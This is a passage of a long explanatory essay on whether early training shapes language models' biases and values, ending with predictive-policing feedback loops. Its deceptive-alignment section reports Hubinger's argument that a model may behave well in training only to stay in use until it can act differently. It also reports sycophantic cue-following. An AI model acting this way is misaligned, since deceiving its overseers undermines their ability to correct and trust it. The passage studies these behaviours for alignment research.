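Grouping by pretrained model did much better than grouping by fine-tuning data, which was not significantly better than chance. The fine-tuning data had a detectable effect when Itzhak and colleagues used 6,000 separate scenario scores instead of 32 averages. In that analysis, the silhouette scores were 0.066 for the pretrained model and 0.034 for the fine-tuning data, both significant.

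Models differed more by pretraining than by fine-tuning data, but the groups overlap heavily. Models with different pretraining were on average only 12 per cent further apart than models with the same pretraining. The figure for fine-tuning data was 4 per cent.

Itzhak and colleagues then checked the result on six models that other developers had fully fine-tuned, three based on Llama2-7B and three on Mistral-7B. Each was trained on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another set of conversations. Grouping the models by pretrained model gave a silhouette of 0.096, compared with 0.014 when grouping them by fine-tuning data. This supports the result without relying on LoRA. But there are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so a random split would match the pretrained models one time in ten. All three Mistral models also came from a single source that supplied none of the Llama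 models, so differences between the developers' methods could account for some of the separation.

### Persistence without an early accident

The experiment supports only the claim that replacing one general-purpose instruction dataset with another changed these models' bias patterns less than replacing the pretrained model did. The pretrained models, OLMo and T5, differ in size and architecture as well as in training text. T5 processes the whole prompt in both directions before it answers, while each position in OLMo can use only the text before it. This could matter because, according to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), restricting a model to earlier text can produce biases about the order of items regardless of the training data. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers would have to pretrain the same design on different collections, which Itzhak and colleagues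 considered too expensive.

The experiment also cannot show path dependence, because each pretrained model came from a single run. To test for it, researchers would have to repeat pretraining with different seeds and check whether the same biases appear each time.

Showing lock-in would also require a harder test. Neither Tulu-2 nor Flan was designed to remove the biases, and both datasets are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus. The biases may have survived because the fine-tuning did little to counteract them.

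LoRA could have exaggerated the persistence, since it leaves the pretrained weights in place. Itzhak and colleagues confirmed that their versions kept at least 85 per cent of the gain in MMLU accuracy from full fine-tuning. The bias scores matched less closely, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5 between the averages over three seeds and the scores of the developers' versions. T5's belief bias on valid arguments was 0.50 after full fine-tuning but 0.10 after LoRA on the smaller Flan. The models are also old and small by current standards, and none had gone through the long reinforcement learning that newer models receive.

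### Following a bias through newer training pipelines

Two projects in 2026 examined the intermediate versions of newer models, although neither measured the classic cognitive biases. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied models that keep giving the same answer when many would do. When they asked a fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B for a random popular butterfly, it chose the monarch all 30 times. It still chose the monarch 93 per cent of the time when the request came in a different setting, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. The random number it gave most often was 42, which it gave 73 per cent of the time, but only 13 per cent in other settings. Vo and colleagues call a preference *deep* if it survives such a change of setting and *shallow* if it does not.

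Of 4,442 questions, the pretrained model showed deep biases on 9.8 per cent and shallow ones on 8.0 per cent. By the end of training, deep biases had risen only to 12.6 per cent, while shallow ones had risen to 38.9 per cent. The deepest biases were the most likely to match the pretrained model's preferred answer. These results fit Itzhak and colleagues' conclusion, and suggest that the wording of a test affects how much of a bias seems to come from fine-tuning.

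Vo and colleagues also trained directly against the biases, using varied answers to 60 questions. Both kinds of bias fell by about two-fifths, deep biases from 10.8 to 6.3 per cent of all questions and shallow ones from 25.0 to 14.7 per cent. Vo and colleagues conclude that deep biases are harder to remove, because they compare the drops in percentage points. When they changed only the model's standing instructions, deep biases did fall proportionally less, by 15 per cent of their starting level compared with 23 per cent for shallow ones. These preferences are hard to remove through instructions, but the experiment does not show that they are locked in against further training.

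Research at first suggested that *cue-following* came from fine-tuning. A model follows a cue if a remark such as "I think the answer is B" makes it abandon a correct answer. In July 2026, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues reported in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* that four of five pretrained models rarely did this. In OLMo-2, the rate rose from 5.3 to 57.7 per cent after the first stage of fine-tuning.

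*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) identifies a flaw in comparing pretrained and fine-tuned models in the chat format that assistants use. Most pretrained models can barely answer questions in that format, so a cue has few correct answers to change. In plain text, pretrained models often followed cues, and fine-tuning made four of six models do so less often.

The October experiments also traced the behaviour to a few *attention heads*, the components a Transformer uses to draw on other parts of its text. In three of five models, resetting eight heads to the outputs they gave without the cue reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the answers the cue had changed, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8 per cent. Restoring these heads' pretrained weights in a fine-tuned model barely changed its behaviour, so fine-tuning had not created the behaviour there. About 200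 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, were enough to make a pretrained Llama model follow cues in chat format as much as one fine-tuned on 939,000 examples.

Fine-tuning can therefore activate a mechanism built during pretraining, and can also change its strength. In 12 of 13 comparisons, a final stage of reinforcement learning made cues more influential. The size of a cue's effect also differed clearly between two assistants that different developers built from the same Llama model. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) gives similar evidence for anchoring. High and low anchors act through much the same connections within a model, but these connections carry over less well between the pretrained and fine-tuned versions. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) suggests that the first fine-tuning stage may be the main reason two variants of OLMo-3 differ in their choices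 between gambles.

### Copying a bias without its cause

If pretraining supplies many of these biases, the simplest explanation is that models inherit them from human text. A model could then reproduce the result of a human bias without the process behind it. For example, a person may dislike wasps after being stung, but a program can associate wasps with unpleasantness just from sentences that mention them.

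The classic demonstration used *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016; final version in *Science*, 2017), Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan adapted the Implicit Association Test to test GloVe, a set of embeddings that an algorithm built from web text. In the original test, people sort words faster when the pairings seem natural to them, such as flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones.

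In place of reaction times, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used the similarity between lists. For each word w they calculated

s(w) = average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words.

The effect size is the average s for flowers minus the average s for insects, divided by the standard deviation of s over all the flower and insect words. It was 1.50, compared with 1.35 in the original experiment with people. For European American names against African American names, it was 1.41 in GloVe and 1.17 in people. The effects in GloVe and in people have the same direction, but their sizes are not directly comparable because the GloVe figures reflect variation between words and the human figures reflect variation between people.

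The embeddings encoded facts as well as prejudices. Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a post about the study, reports that an occupation's closeness to feminine words predicted the share of women among its US workers. The post also proposes that research on people should assume prejudice spreads through language alone until evidence shows otherwise. If that is right, people and models could acquire some prejudices in a similar way, though this would not explain how the prejudices got into the language.

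Modern chatbots also copy choices described in a prompt, even when those choices carry no information. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would prefer the larger amount, yet the models went on to favour Tenits about as strongly as when the prompt described people who gave up money to get them.

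In another experiment, the models read that participants in a study were *loss averse*, meaning that they gave losses more weight than equal gains. The models became more loss averse, and it made no difference whether the study had 43 participants or 10,583. With no study to read, GPT-4o gave losses about 1.09 times the weight of gains. After reading the abstract of a paper that reported strong loss aversion, it gave them 1.79 times the weight, although the paper treats loss aversion as a bias. But that prompt told the model to use only the information provided, so the model may partly have been following instructions. These experiments also show models copying from a prompt, which is not direct evidence of how they learn from training text.

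Newer results are hard to explain by simple copying. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave 30 of Malberg's tests, five for each of six biases, to seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Only anchoring appeared in the human direction. Framing was reliably reversed, whereas OLMo and T5 had both shown it in the human direction after their developers fine-tuned them. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce any model's overall bias. Newer models may overcorrect for biases described in their training data, but Kraishan did not test this, and five tests per bias is a small sample.

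The most direct test of inheritance would be to pretrain the same architecture on one collection of human text that contains a bias and on another in which the bias is missing or reversed. A copied bias should disappear or reverse with the text, while one that comes from the architecture or the learning process should remain. An easier test is to use situations without any human precedent. If a model forms a stereotype about an invented group using only the results of its own choices, it can't have copied that stereotype from anyone. Even then, the process might not be the human one. For example, a model that favours certain positions in a list because it can only use earlier text didn't copy that bias, but people don't read under that restriction.

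## Whether safety training works better early

Safety training targets particular traits, such as honesty and a readiness to refuse dangerous requests, whereas the cross-tuning experiment used general-purpose instruction data. Developers usually start safety training after pretraining. If traits that form early tend to persist, starting sooner would be better, and developers could learn a lot about the finished model by checking it halfway through training. If training produces much the same model whatever happens early on, early checks and interventions are less useful.

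### Two extreme cases

In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), Hebbar and Hubinger describe two extremes, and real training must fall somewhere between them. They use "path dependence" more loosely than Page does, to mean any sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. They use *circuit* to mean a group of connected parts of a network that together do one job.

At maximum path dependence, the final model depends heavily on which circuits it learned early. These vary from run to run, and later training builds on them without deleting any. The model's main properties therefore stay much the same from the middle of training onwards, even if the model becomes far more capable. At minimum path dependence, similar runs produce the same final model, and the order of learning makes no difference. New circuits often replace old ones, so the model's properties can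 change drastically near the end of training.

One of their examples has four features. A model may learn A or B first. A makes C easier to learn, and B makes D easier to learn, but no model can have both C and D. Suppose that C is a willingness to accept correction and D is a form of deception. Finding C or D shortly before the end of training then shows how the model will turn out, and speeding up the learning of A can make C more likely. A model with D might eventually change to C, but training stops before it does. In a contrasting example, a later component, E, destroys both C and D. The same inspection would then be misleading, because any safety that came with C would disappear just before training ends.

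Hebbar and Hubinger break path dependence down into eight components:

- **Variance across runs:** how much models from different seeds differ.
- **Sensitivity to the setup:** how much small changes in the training procedure alter the result.
- **Distinct clusters:** whether models fall into a few clear types or spread out along a spectrum.
- **Stability of clusters:** whether a model stays in its type once training has put it there.
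- **Predictive power:** whether the half-trained model shows how the final one will turn out.
- **Sensitivity to early interventions:** whether a few special examples or a little human feedback early on changes the final model.
- **Survival of circuits:** whether early circuits remain or later ones replace them.
- **Closed-form inductive bias:** whether someone could tell which of two final models is more likely just by inspecting them, for example by counting their parts, without working through the order of learning. A "yes" here points to low path dependence.

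The one-weight network with two valleys has stable clusters in this sense. A nudge to the trained weight has a permanent effect if it pushes the weight over the hump. Otherwise, the effect fades completely.

Hebbar and Hubinger "hypothesize without proof" that the eight components go together. The image networks trained from different seeds suggest that the components don't always do so, since these networks settled into separate basins early but hardly varied in average accuracy. High path dependence would also have drawbacks. Two laboratories that followed almost the same recipe could end up with models that had different values, and it would be hard to design training that reliably favoured a particular kind of model, such as the simplest one that fits the data.

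### The argument about deceptive alignment

A model is *deceptively aligned* if it behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other goal, such as staying in use until it can act differently. Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) argues that this is the default outcome of machine learning, with separate arguments for training with high path dependence and training with low path dependence.

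The argument assumes that future training will be so demanding that a model must fully understand what its developers want to do well. Three kinds of model would meet this standard. One has the same goals as its developers. Another aims to find out what they want and do it. The third understands what they want but doesn't care, and complies for its own purposes. All three behave identically during training, so which one training produces depends on the learner's inductive bias.

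If path dependence is high, the route training takes to each kind of model matters. Hubinger asks how much each step improves performance, because gradient descent favours the steepest improvements. He also asks how many steps the route needs, because a longer route gives training more chances to leave it. According to *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the steps towards deception improve performance a lot, which makes that route more likely.

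If path dependence is low, training finds the simplest model that fits the data, whatever path it takes. Hubinger argues that deceptive models are simpler than aligned ones. All three kinds of model need much the same knowledge of the world and ability to plan, so they differ mainly in how complicated their goals are, and a deceptive model's goal can be simpler than what humans want. One critic replied that a deceptive model must still contain a full description of what the developers want, and a way to consult it, or it would do badly in training. It is therefore unclear whether the simpler goal makes the whole model simpler. Deceptive models would probably also need more computation. According to the summary, penalising computation probably would not help, because the resulting models would not perform well enough to compete. The summary also describes the claims as somewhat speculative.

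Deception is therefore likely on either account, but only high path dependence would give developers much chance of preventing it by intervening early. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence. One reason was *grokking*, in which a network fails on new arithmetic problems for a long time and then learns the exact rule. Another was Mingard and colleagues' finding that gradient descent reaches particular solutions about as often as they appear among randomly sampled weights that fit the data. As evidence for high path dependence, Hubinger cited McCoy and colleagues' BERT models and reinforcement learning, where identical setups can succeed or fail by chance.

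### Objections to the framework

Several readers questioned whether there is a single answer. In the comments on Hebbar and Hubinger's post, one argued that some training processes are probably highly path dependent and others are not, so developers could choose how path dependent their training is. The reader also pointed out that low path dependence is hard to prove, because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on almost every input.

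Another commenter offered evidence against path dependence. *Induction heads* are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They form suddenly, and at around the same point in training, across a range of model sizes and designs. However, the commenter had also found that the timing was very sensitive to how a model represents each word's position.

Another dispute was about outcomes that almost never happen by chance. One commenter argued that even if all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts led to the same result, a simple early nudge might still produce the exception, since singling out an outcome that rare takes only about 50 yes-or-no choices (2⁵⁰ is roughly 10¹⁵). The commenter's example was a small network that had a penalty on the size of its weights for about the first 100 steps. It drew a different boundary between two classes than ordinary training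 did, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 more steps. An opponent accepted that such nudges probably work but would not call this path dependence, because the path makes no difference under ordinary randomness. The commenter was asking whether developers can steer a run, while the opponent was asking whether two laboratories will get different models by accident.

A reader of Hubinger's talk doubted that its assumptions produce path dependence. Hubinger seems to assume that every step reduces the loss on all the training data, and that training never moves between models with equal loss. If so, shuffling the data would not change the sequence of updates. This is a fair point about data order, but the starting weights could still matter, as they do in the two-valley example.

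### Ossification

Evidence that pretraining can hinder later learning predates this debate. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) compared models that learned the programming language Python from scratch with models that had first trained on ordinary text. Pretraining helped greatly when Python data were scarce. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, it was worth about 1,000 times that much additional Python. This benefit grew as the 0.18th power of the amount of Python, so ten times as much Python raised it by a factor of only 1.5.

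When Python training data was plentiful, the smallest models did better without pretraining. Hernandez and colleagues estimated how much Python a model of each size needed to get within 1 per cent of its best possible loss. Small pretrained models never caught up with those trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times that amount. Hernandez and colleagues called this effect *ossification* and compared pretraining to a particularly bad set of starting weights.

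Hernandez and colleagues were more cautious about the result than one commenter, who cited it as proof that current training is highly path dependent. They took their settings from training on text from scratch, and thought that better tuning might fix the problem in the pretrained models and that large models might behave differently. In Pawlak's experiments with blurred images, changing the step size alone made a large difference. *Uncovering Neural Scaling Laws in Molecular Representation Learning* (2023) suggests that ossification also occurs in models of molecules, because pretraining helped less as the fine-tuning data grew. However, this would happen even if the weights had not become any harder to change.

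### Three claims about early safety data

Ossification concerns how well a model learns a new task, which is a separate matter from whether it keeps its early values. Discussions of early values often merge three claims:

- Early data have *larger effects* than the same data would have later.
- Early effects *last longer* once training has moved on to something else.
- Late training *only covers* early behaviour, which remains in the model and can return.

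A larger effect does not necessarily last longer. A document near the end of training might have a large effect that soon fades, while an early one might have a small effect that lasts. To test whether earlier training has larger effects, researchers have to train models on the same data at different points. To test how long the effects last, they also have to give every model the same further training afterwards. To show that later training covers up an old behaviour rather than removing it, they need evidence that the behaviour is still there, for instance that it returns after training that did not teach it.

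### Whether early data have larger effects

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether text about AI in the pretraining data affects how a model behaves as an AI assistant. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. For two of the models, about 1 per cent of the text came from synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems behaved well or badly. The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of situations. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

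| Pretraining text | Situations like those in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the ordinary model's 45 per cent may reflect weak preferences more than a strong tendency to misbehave. The documents about aligned AI clearly had a large effect, including in situations they did not describe.

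In further runs, Tice and colleagues added the documents only during the last 9 per cent or the last 1 per cent of training before fine-tuning. Adding them later produced the largest changes in behaviour, although these models saw only about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as those that had the documents throughout. This is the opposite of what we would expect if data had larger effects early in training. However, the step size rose again at the start of the 9 per cent stage, which may have made the data in that stage more influential.

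Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied the starting point more systematically. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, and introduced safety data at the start of pretraining, after 20 per cent of it, after 60 per cent, or never. These data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. Until they introduced the safety data, they used only text that a filter had rated safe.

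With the usual method of generating text, the models that started at 20 or 60 per cent gave the fewest harmful answers before and after instruction training. After further fine-tuning on mathematics, the model that started at 20 per cent was the safest. The model that had seen only safe text was the least safe before fine-tuning.

Starting safety training immediately worked best with a different method of generating text, called SafeBeam. This method uses a special tag that marked harmful passages in some of the safety data. It keeps several possible continuations of an answer and repeatedly drops the half most likely to lead to the tag. SafeBeam depends on a reliable association between the tag and harmful content, and models trained with the tag from the beginning had more training on this association. A simple classifier could also separate harmful from harmless text more easily using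 these models' internal representations.

Models that started earlier also saw more safety data, so their better results with SafeBeam could come from quantity alone. But quantity can't explain why models that started later did better with ordinary generation. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn language and general facts before it can absorb safety data properly. All three models that received safety data kept receiving it until pretraining ended, so the experiment does not show how long the effects of purely early data would last.

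### Whether early effects last longer

Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models in the same way, first on conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The benefit of pretraining with extra documents about aligned AI lasted through this fine-tuning. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with those documents chose misaligned actions 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The model pretrained with documents about misaligned AI was the worst before fine-tuning but did better than the ordinary model afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away.

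Fine-tuning also changed the comparison between early and late documents. Models given documents about aligned AI throughout training now chose misaligned actions 13.2 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 15.2 per cent for models given them only in the last 1 per cent. This fits the claim that early effects last longer, but the difference is only two percentage points, each figure comes from a single pretraining run, and the first group was given far more of the documents.

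The fine-tuning was also a weak test of lock-in because its safety examples mostly concerned users who wanted toxic or dangerous content, while the test questions were about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. In later studies of *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, results differ on how well such effects survive later training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites work in which the effects persisted through reinforcement learning, and other work in which they tended to disappear when models were trained to reason.

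The strength of the later training may explain some of these differences. *Value Drifts* (2025) finds that the first stage of fine-tuning largely sets the values a model expresses, and that further training on popular datasets of preferred and rejected answers barely changes them. This is mainly because the preferred and rejected answers in those datasets express similar values. When researchers used artificial pairs with a bigger difference in values, the same kind of training overrode the earlier values.

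### Whether late training only covers earlier behaviour

The best evidence for covering comes from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which created the safety data Sam and colleagues later used. Before any fine-tuning, a model with ordinary pretraining completed 44 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 11 per cent for a safety-pretrained one. Instruction training that included refusals then brought the rate close to zero for every model. The difference reappeared when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmless school mathematics problems. The table shows how often models with different pretraining data gave harmful answers after this fine-tuning.

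| Pretraining data | Harmful answers after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus harm tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Mathematics problems don't teach a model how to answer dangerous requests, so the ordinary model must have kept that ability while it was refusing them. Maini and colleagues conclude that "alignment is not unlearning". But practice at answering every question may have made the model more likely to comply, so the old tendency may not have come back unchanged.

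The experiment provides weaker evidence that safety training works better because it comes early. Maini and colleagues' pretraining data included about 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, far more than the safety examples used in fine-tuning. Models taught the harm tag only in fine-tuning gave harmful answers about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for models taught it in pretraining, but the models taught only in fine-tuning also saw the tag far less. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites this work as showing that the stage at which data enter training determines how durably they shape a model, but the comparison can't establish that because the amounts of data were so different. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) acknowledges this difference and finds that safety pretraining also makes models less useful for other tasks.

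Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a reason why earlier behaviour returns. They describe models as *elastic*, because further fine-tuning tends to pull them back towards what they learned in pretraining. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model in three stages and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies on answers from later ones, and later copies on answers from earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. But the two directions used different target answers, and the earlier copies' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

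In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on a larger number of safe answers started out safer but deteriorated faster, and eventually became less safe than those trained on fewer. The decline then slowed, which they interpret as the model getting close to its pretrained behaviour. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

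Their theory attributes the pull to the amount of pretraining data. It treats a model as if it had compressed all its training data together, so that its predictions are an average weighted by the size of each dataset:

p = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂) / (n₁ + n₂).

Suppose 10 per cent of a million pretraining examples are refusals, and all 1,000 alignment examples are. Refusals then make up about 10.1 per cent of the combined data, so the alignment data have hardly any effect. The theory also predicts that a small new dataset will disturb the model's fit to the alignment data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

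This formula does not depend on which dataset came first. In Page's terms, it describes a phat-dependent process, so it gives no reason to think that early data have more influence because they are early. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) gives the same explanation in terms of volume. But real training is clearly sensitive to order as well. A few thousand alignment examples can change a model's behaviour far more than the average allows, and the language models that switched from English to German lost most of their English despite training on equal amounts of both.

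Some of the effect may also have come from fragility. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, a model with one billion weights. After instruction training, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 2 to 3 per cent lower on several tests than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better beforehand. They also found that the same amount of change to the weights did more damage in models with longer pretraining, even when the change was random noise. This differs from ossification, which would mean that the weights had become too hard to change.

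They explain this with a simple linear network that learns the strongest patterns in its data first. If the network has d inputs and d outputs, and noise of typical size γ disturbs each weight, learning another pattern of strength σ changes the loss by about

σ(2dγ² − σ).

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, this is σ(0.5 − σ). A pattern of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3, but one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Longer pretraining eventually adds only weak patterns, which improve the undisturbed network but increase the damage that noise does.

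This matters for Ji and colleagues' finding about the amount of pretraining, which came from versions of TinyLlama trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. TinyLlama is about the same size as OLMo-1B, whose performance after fine-tuning began to decline beyond 2.5 trillion tokens. The versions with more pretraining may have lost their safe behaviour faster because any change harmed them more, rather than because they were returning to their pretrained behaviour. Adding random noise to the safety-trained versions would help separate the two explanations, since noise does not favour unsafe answers. Springer and colleagues did not find the decline in a seven-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so fragility is a less likely explanation for the faster reversion Ji and colleagues saw in larger models.

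## Crime forecasts that choose their own data

The data behind a crime forecast depend partly on earlier forecasts, whereas developers chose the data in the pretraining experiments. *Predictive policing* software uses records of past crime to recommend where officers should patrol, and whatever the officers find there goes into the records for the next forecast. Crime in unpatrolled places is recorded only if a resident reports it, so an early decision about where to patrol can affect the data used for all later ones.

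### How the forecast is updated

PredPol, one of the most widely used programs of this kind in the United States, adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. It divides a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet and estimates a rate of incidents for each box r at time t:

λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

μᵣ is the box's background rate, and the sum runs over the times tᵢ of earlier recorded incidents there. Each incident raises the estimate by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, for example, a new incident adds 0.02 expected incidents per day at first and half as much a week later. The boxes with the highest estimates become the patrol targets for the next shift. In the large US jurisdiction that Jabri (2023) studied in *Algorithmic Policing*, there were 24 per district.

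The formula treats all recorded incidents alike, whether a resident reported them or a patrol discovered them.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They also estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. In 2011, the algorithm would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

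This disparity is an inherited bias rather than a result of feedback, because the algorithm was working from historical records that its own forecasts had not affected. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac added 20 per cent to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and included the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime rates between targeted and other locations then grew much wider than in the original run.

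One objection was that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Lum and Isaac replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, on the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's website, that they had chosen drug crime because health surveys offered an independent check. They added that any reasonable model would have made similar predictions from the same records. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) also found four police forces that had used PredPol to predict drug crimes, despite the company's advice against it.

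### Patrols as draws from an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the feedback with a version of the Pólya urn. One officer patrols two areas, A and B, and each ball in the urn stands for a recorded incident in one of them. Every day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers an incident, he or she adds another ball for that area. In the model, the chance of discovering an incident on a visit equals the area's true crime rate, which is a generous assumption.

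If both areas have the same crime rate, the model is an ordinary Pólya urn that runs more slowly, because days without a discovery change nothing. The long-run share of patrols that go to A follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. If A starts with 20 balls and B with 10, perhaps because police used to visit A twice as often, A's long-run share averages 67 per cent. About two-thirds of runs end between 58 and 75 per cent, and the officer never learns that the areas have the same crime rate.

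Now suppose that the crime rate is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B. If x is A's current share of the balls, the chance that the next new ball is for A is

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x)).

This is always less than x as long as both areas have balls. If the shares are equal, for example, it is 47.6 per cent. Ensign and colleagues show that B eventually receives almost all the patrols, whatever the starting numbers.

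This is a *runaway feedback loop*, because it turns a difference of one percentage point into a complete imbalance. But it is not equilibrium dependence in Page's sense, because every history leads to the same result. As with petrol cars, reinforcement exaggerates an advantage that existed from the start. When the crime rates are equal, the long-run split does depend on history, but it is not completely one-sided.

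However, the takeover can be extremely slow. Ignoring chance fluctuations, when B's number of balls grows by a factor of k, A's grows by a factor of k^(10/11). If A starts with 20 balls and B with 10, B catches up only when each has about 20,480. With one patrol a day, this would take more than a thousand years, and A would get most of the patrols until then despite having less crime. Page warns that some processes settle too slowly for their long-run behaviour to be informative, and this is one of them. Over any period that matters to a city, the starting records could still decide which area gets more patrols.

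Real systems also discard old incidents, which can speed up the takeover. In one simulation, Ensign and colleagues gave every ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. The two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents started with 609 and 379 balls and had estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents per day. In proportion to these rates, the busier area should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but within 1,000 days it was receiving nearly all of them. Removing balls also makes complete lock-in possible, because an area that loses its last ball can never be drawn again.

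Whether such a result is a mistake depends on the goal. Ensign and colleagues want each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime. A police force that wanted only to discover as many incidents as possible would send every patrol to the area with the higher crime rate, if it knew which area that was.

### Correcting for where police look

The proposed correction is to discard some of the incidents that officers discover, and to discard more of them in areas that officers visit often. After a discovery, the officer draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the second ball belongs to the other area. The chances of adding a ball on any day are then

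- for A: x × 0.10 × (1 − x)
- for B: (1 − x) × 0.11 × x.

The factor x(1 − x) appears in both, so new balls always arrive in the ratio 10 to 11. Suppose that A currently gets 900 of every 1,000 patrols:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 900 | 100 |
| Expected discoveries | 90 | 11 |
| Share of discoveries kept | 10% | 90% |
| Discoveries kept | 9 | 9.9 |

Without the correction, A would appear from the records to have about eight times as much crime as B. The correction moves the split towards 47.6 per cent for A and 52.4 per cent for B from any starting point, because the colour of each new ball no longer depends on the urn's contents.

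The correction throws away about 82 of the 101 discoveries in this example. An alternative that keeps them all is to divide each area's count by its share of patrols, which gives 100 for A and 110 for B. Survey statisticians use the same weighting when some people are more likely than others to be in a sample. Neither method can help if an area gets no patrols.

Ensign and colleagues also applied the filter to the data going into PredPol, without changing the program itself. In 300 simulated years, the patrol split varied widely from run to run without the filter. With the filter, the split still fluctuated, but around the correct ratio.

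### Incidents that residents report

Residents can report crime whether or not an officer is nearby. Let w be the weight of residents' reports in the data, and 1 − w the weight of patrol discoveries. If reports match the true crime rates, the split settles where new balls arrive in the same proportions as the balls already in the urn:

x = 0.10[(1 − w)x + w] / (0.10[(1 − w)x + w] + 0.11[(1 − w)(1 − x) + w]).

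Solving this for different weights gives the following long-run shares.

| Weight of residents' reports | Patrols to A | Patrols to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 29.0% | 71.0% |
| 20% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| 50% | 46.4% | 53.6% |
| 100% | 47.6% | 52.4% |

Giving reports even a small weight prevents one area from eventually receiving all the patrols. If the two crime rates are equal, any weight above zero eventually brings the split to 50:50, wherever it started. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that reports don't remove the distortion entirely. With equal weights, their formula gives the busier Oakland area 59.9 per cent of patrols instead of 56.7.

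Residents supply most of the data on many crimes. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), about 80 per cent of reported crimes come from victims or witnesses and about 6 per cent from police at the scene. Runaway feedback is therefore a more serious concern for drug possession, which rarely has a victim to report it, than for burglary.

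But reporting rates vary between places. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) used a simulation based on survey data from Bogotá to show that this variation could move predicted hot spots away from high-crime areas where few victims go to the police. This bias would persist even without an early chance event, and the correction for patrols would not remove it.

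### Evidence from real patrols

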